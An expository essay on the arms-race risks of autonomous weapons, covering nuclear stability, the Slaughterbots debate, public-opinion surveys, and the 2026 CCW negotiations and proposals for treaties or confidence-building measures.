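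In a talk on the argument of his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", Horowitz examined two features of autonomous weapons: they may fight faster, and people may have less control over what they do (summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*). Either can be dangerous without the other. A weapon that people control poorly might attack the wrong target even in a slow-moving crisis. Speed could be dangerous even if every weapon worked perfectly, because leaders might fear losing a conventional war before they had time to think. In 2026, Horowitz warned that a nuclear state with that fear might plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

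Horowitz does not expect all nuclear states to react this way. He argues in his 2026 article that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack (its "second-strike capability"), the less likely it is to adopt AI dangerously. A state whose submarines would survive an attack has time to check whether an alarm is real, while one that might lose its whole arsenal within minutes has more reason to let a machine decide. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting than the United States, which promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

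Russia fits this less well. It has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, although experts disagree about whether it exists. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its conventional forces being weaker than America's, which is a different motive from doubting that it could retaliate. He also says there is not yet enough evidence to test any theory about AI and nuclear stability, including his own.

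If he is right, AI could still cause the problem indirectly, by making states less confident that their weapons would survive. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might find submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. A launcher can move before a missile reaches it, and it is hard to track anything or send signals at sea. AI might even help in a crisis by detecting a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to check it.

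### Spread to small states and armed groups

Altmann and Sauer, like the signatories of the 2015 letter, expected autonomous weapons to spread because they are easy to build. They added that thieves can copy the software. The number of countries developing armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and Hamas, Hizbullah and Islamic State had already used armed drones. A group that did not mind killing the wrong people might need only a very crude autonomous weapon.

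In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. A company presents the drones as a military product, and unknown attackers soon use them to murder politicians and students. The following month, Scharre argued in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. Russell, Max Tegmark and two colleagues replied to him in January 2018.

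Both sides agreed that engineers could build the drones. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a wartime crash programme might need less than two years. Scharre's objections, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, concerned four other assumptions in the film that he called "questionable, at best" or "completely fanciful". He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that governments could not keep such weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise attacks on that scale. The main differences were these:

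| Question | Scharre | Russell and his colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Could the drones become weapons of mass destruction? | Very unlikely | Plausible, because an attacker can launch any number without needing more pilots |
| Would defences work? | Yes, and even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film | Russell knew of no effective defence against a large swarm |
| What would a ban achieve? | It would not stop terrorists from making crude weapons | It would prevent mass production, as the chemical weapons treaty has |

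In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre attributed the disagreement largely to "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology". It also concerned the number of weapons involved. Russell accepted that it would become easier for small groups to make a few autonomous weapons. But he thought they would have little reason to, because they could fly a few dozen drones by hand and would need autonomy only for tens of thousands.

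The attacks that Scharre cited in early 2018 were much smaller. Armed groups had sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi oil tanker. Scharre predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, but not large enough to make the drones weapons of mass destruction. These attacks cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expected small attacks.

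Later events have weakened one argument on each side. Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, but the Pentagon now plans to buy hundreds of thousands of small drones. These are for fighting other armies, but large stocks would give thieves and smugglers more to take. Russell believed that small groups had no reason to use autonomy. That argument looks weaker now because jamming gives even a group with a single drone a reason to want it.

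The weapons could also help dictators against their own people, because they would fire on civilians when ordered to. Scharre has pointed out that human security forces sometimes refuse such orders, as some did when communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe.

### Whether public opposition would last

Public opposition might slow this competition, but it may be weakest when a rival has already begun. Political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that most opposed fully autonomous weapons, with active-duty troops the most strongly opposed (*How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, 2013). The troops' response supports the argument that soldiers want weapons they can control.

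In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested whether that opposition depended on circumstances. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question in a survey experiment, in which researchers give people different information and compare their answers. Opposition weakened when the weapons offered a military advantage over the alternatives, or when rivals were building them. Horowitz told The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*) that if adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology, "all of a sudden those morals ...".

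Carpenter objected to Horowitz's method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). They disagreed partly about law, because campaigners say that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience" and cite this as a legal reason to ban them. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that Carpenter's survey was "path-breaking" and had been his starting point. Their results are compatible, because Americans can dislike these weapons and still want them once an enemy has them. But respondents were answering questions about imaginary situations and might react differently to a real rival or to news of a real accident.

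## Can international rules restrain the competition?

No treaty yet restrains competition in autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia can each block one in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026, the CCW's member states agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Countries that want a binding treaty could write one elsewhere, but those with the strongest armies would probably not join. They are more likely to join voluntary agreements, which might prevent some accidents but would not limit the weapons.

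### Whether a ban is realistic

Critics called the 2015 letter's proposal unrealistic within days. Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist at IEEE Spectrum, pointed out that anyone could buy a phone-controlled quadcopter in a toy shop for about $300. He expected companies to keep improving its range and autonomy for commercial reasons, so he thought no treaty could stop people from building armed versions. He wanted engineers to work on making armed robots behave ethically instead. Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, objected that governments would keep developing the weapons in secret because they feared that others were doing the same. The signatories expected this same fear to start an arms race.

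Russell, Walsh and Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that they wanted a treaty under which rivals would hold back together, and were not asking any country to disarm alone. They cited earlier agreements on chemical and biological weapons. They also thought Ackerman's hope for ethical robots was inconsistent, because if trained soldiers broke the laws of war so often that robots would do better, it made little sense to trust dictators and terrorists to program their robots to obey those laws.

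Ackerman was probably right that a treaty could not stop a hobbyist from arming a quadcopter, but it might stop armies from ordering a million armed ones, which was the danger Russell cared about most.

Earlier weapons treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to make them. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty banning them. Even so, most armies gave up both kinds of weapon. The closest precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states added to the CCW in 1995 before any army had used them. It had 111 parties by May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

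Armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, but they value drones far more. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Hegseth attributes most of this year's casualties in Ukraine to drones. People still pilot most of those drones, but jamming gives armies a reason to want autonomous ones.

### Checking compliance

Governments are more willing to give up a weapon if they can check that their rivals have done so too. Inspectors can count missiles or watch a factory destroy its stocks of nerve gas. Autonomy is much harder to inspect because it lies largely in software. An update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous within hours without changing its appearance. An inspector who read the code would learn only what the drone could do that day. Few armies would allow even that, because a foreign inspector might learn how to defeat the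 weapon.

Frank Sauer, the political scientist who warned with Jürgen Altmann about clashes between swarms, therefore proposes regulating how people use weapons rather than how many they own. A state could keep any number of drones, but people would have to control the attacks. In 2013 Altmann and another physicist, Mark Gubrud, suggested a way to check compliance with such a rule. Armed forces would keep tamper-proof records of what each weapon's operator saw and ordered, and investigators could request the record of a suspicious attack.

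This would avoid the problem of counting identical machines, but it would reveal violations only after the fact, and only if the accused government handed over its records. The rule would also be hardest to follow where armies most want autonomy. When an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can neither see the target nor approve the attack.

### The talks in Geneva

The CCW's members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), open to all member states, to discuss the subject further and recommend options.

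The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agenda as well as a treaty. Countries with advanced technology are more likely to attend talks in which nobody can outvote them, and Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules on these weapons would work only if those countries took part. But consensus also lets a country that wants no rules attend and block them.

In 2023 the members asked the Group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the parts of a possible agreement, without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. The Dutch chair wrote a draft, which the Group revised at each session. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was already good enough to begin negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70 a year later.

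### What the General Assembly has asked for

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no country can veto its resolutions, but they do not oblige anyone to disarm. It adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025. In the Assembly's latest, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), member states expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", using the same words as in 2023 and 2024. The researchers' 2015 warning has thus become standard diplomatic language, but the resolutions refer only to the risk of a race, so a state could vote for them without believing that one had begun.

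The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each text first:

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on states' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finish the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move to negotiations in the CCW |

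Overall support has barely changed, although the requests have become more demanding. The United States, however, voted for the 2023 text but voted against in October 2026, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, while China abstained.

### The September 2026 report

On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted a report by consensus. Its most useful part is a shared description of the weapons, which took the Group years to agree on. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. The final version excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time to strike. That generally leaves out drones that home in on a target their pilot has picked, like many of those used in Ukraine.

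The Group listed steps that states should take to obey existing law. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and limit the kinds of target and the area and duration of an operation. They should make sure people can switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators trusting a machine too much. The experts agreed that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to the machine.

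They agreed on much less about what to forbid. Before the session, a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had singled out several prohibitions in the July draft. By November, the ICRC complained that the Group had not agreed on specific prohibitions and had only restated general principles of the laws of war. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross said that a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict had broad support but was dropped from the final text. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would cover the armed quadcopter in the 2015 letter.

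### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of that year. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates had to meet informally all week and never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

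They had three main proposals in front of them. The first two rows below come from working papers that governments submitted beforehand, and the last shows what they finally agreed:

| Proposal | What the Group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
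| Compromise proposal at the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

A protocol is a treaty attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it binds only the states that join it. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or at least open to one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

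The Americans argued that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changed, and that governments could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. They also said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

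Russia would not accept negotiations of any kind. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for the pro-treaty group Lex International, described how the text changed. On Thursday evening the main parts of the compromise proposal were still in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand, then a protocol again, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

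At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text that would have had them "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules had compromised because they feared leaving with nothing.

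The Associated Press confirmed the change of verb and the lack of any commitment to binding rules in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), published by ABC News. Under the final document, the Group must write an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that explains how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement those laws. The Group will also consider whether the laws need developing. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The Group will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027, and it will again need consensus on both the instrument and the recommendation.

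### Progress or failure

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that it might be only a partial success.

The changes in the Group's mandate give the optimists some support. In 2021 its task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 the task became to write the elements of an instrument, and now it is to write the instrument itself. The members have also set a date by which the Group must take a position on whether the instrument should be binding.

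The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, though it thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Tegmark said the consensus rule had produced "an empty agreement", and that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks.

The critics have the stronger case if the aim is to restrain the main competitors. Moving from elements to an instrument took three years and did not require the United States or Russia to accept any new limit. Either can still prevent a binding protocol in 2028. The American government has explained in writing why it does not want one, and Russia would not promise to negotiate. Unless one of these governments changes its mind, the most likely result is a non-binding document or another extension.

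### A treaty made elsewhere

Countries that want binding rules have negotiated outside the CCW before. After it failed to produce a full ban on landmines, a group of states negotiated one themselves and signed it in Ottawa in 1997. Another group did the same for cluster munitions through the Oslo Process. Countries could also use the General Assembly, which adopted a treaty regulating the arms trade by a vote in 2013 after three countries had blocked consensus on it.

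Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that a similar process for autonomous weapons would depend on what the CCW achieves by 2028, and on whether the pro-treaty countries are willing to move if it achieves little. Løvold thinks they have to move now. The drawback of waiting is that armies will have bought many more drones by 2028 and written plans that rely on them. But moving early might lose the support of governments that would back a treaty only if everyone had first tried the CCW.

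A separate treaty could ban its members from making, buying or exporting certain autonomous weapons. If enough countries with industries that could supply these weapons joined, the weapons would become harder to obtain, and public stigma might discourage companies even in countries that stayed out. This could slow the spread to smaller states and, to some extent, to armed groups, but it would not stop someone from putting downloaded software on a commercial drone.

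A treaty on autonomous weapons would do much less to restrain competition between the strongest armies. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and their votes in October give little reason to expect them to join this one. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, recently withdrew from the landmine treaty because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion. A government in their position would be under similar pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons if Russia were building them.

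### Agreements short of a treaty

Scharre and Horowitz put more hope in confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of unintended war. These require rivals only to recognise that neither would gain from an accident, not to give up a weapon they want or let in inspectors.

The broadest attempt so far is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, while Horowitz was at the Pentagon. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They promised to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it, and have senior officials oversee the most serious uses. They also promised to build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

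These promises address the danger of rushed testing, and an army that kept them would probably field fewer unreliable weapons. But the Declaration does not ban any weapons, and nobody checks whether governments comply. Russia and China have not endorsed it, so it does little to reassure the Pentagon that its main rivals are testing carefully.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre also proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed after their navies had harassed each other and several ships had collided. The agreement set rules for warships and aircraft that met at close quarters, including a ban on simulating attacks on each other's ships, but it did not require either country to give up any ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go over complaints.

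A similar agreement on drones could limit how close they may come to another country's forces and specify how they should signal what they are doing. Governments could also agree in advance how to tell each other that an attack was a malfunction, which would make it easier to persuade an angry enemy that a killing was accidental. Only the two rivals would need to agree, so the United States and China could sign such an agreement without waiting for the other members of the CCW. The two countries have agreed on a narrow point before, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

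The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union becomes a weaker model as machines get faster. It relied on captains who could recognise a dangerous manoeuvre and turn away, while two swarms might open fire before anyone could contact the other side. Each country would have to program rules about distance into its weapons beforehand, and neither could easily check the other's software. A government that wanted to start a war could also ignore such an agreement or claim that a deliberate attack was a malfunction.

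Voluntary measures could also make a treaty less likely if governments treat them as a substitute. The American paper of 4 November recommended a non-binding document in place of a protocol. But a country could join an incidents agreement and still support a treaty, and the agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental clash between armies that no treaty is likely to bind.
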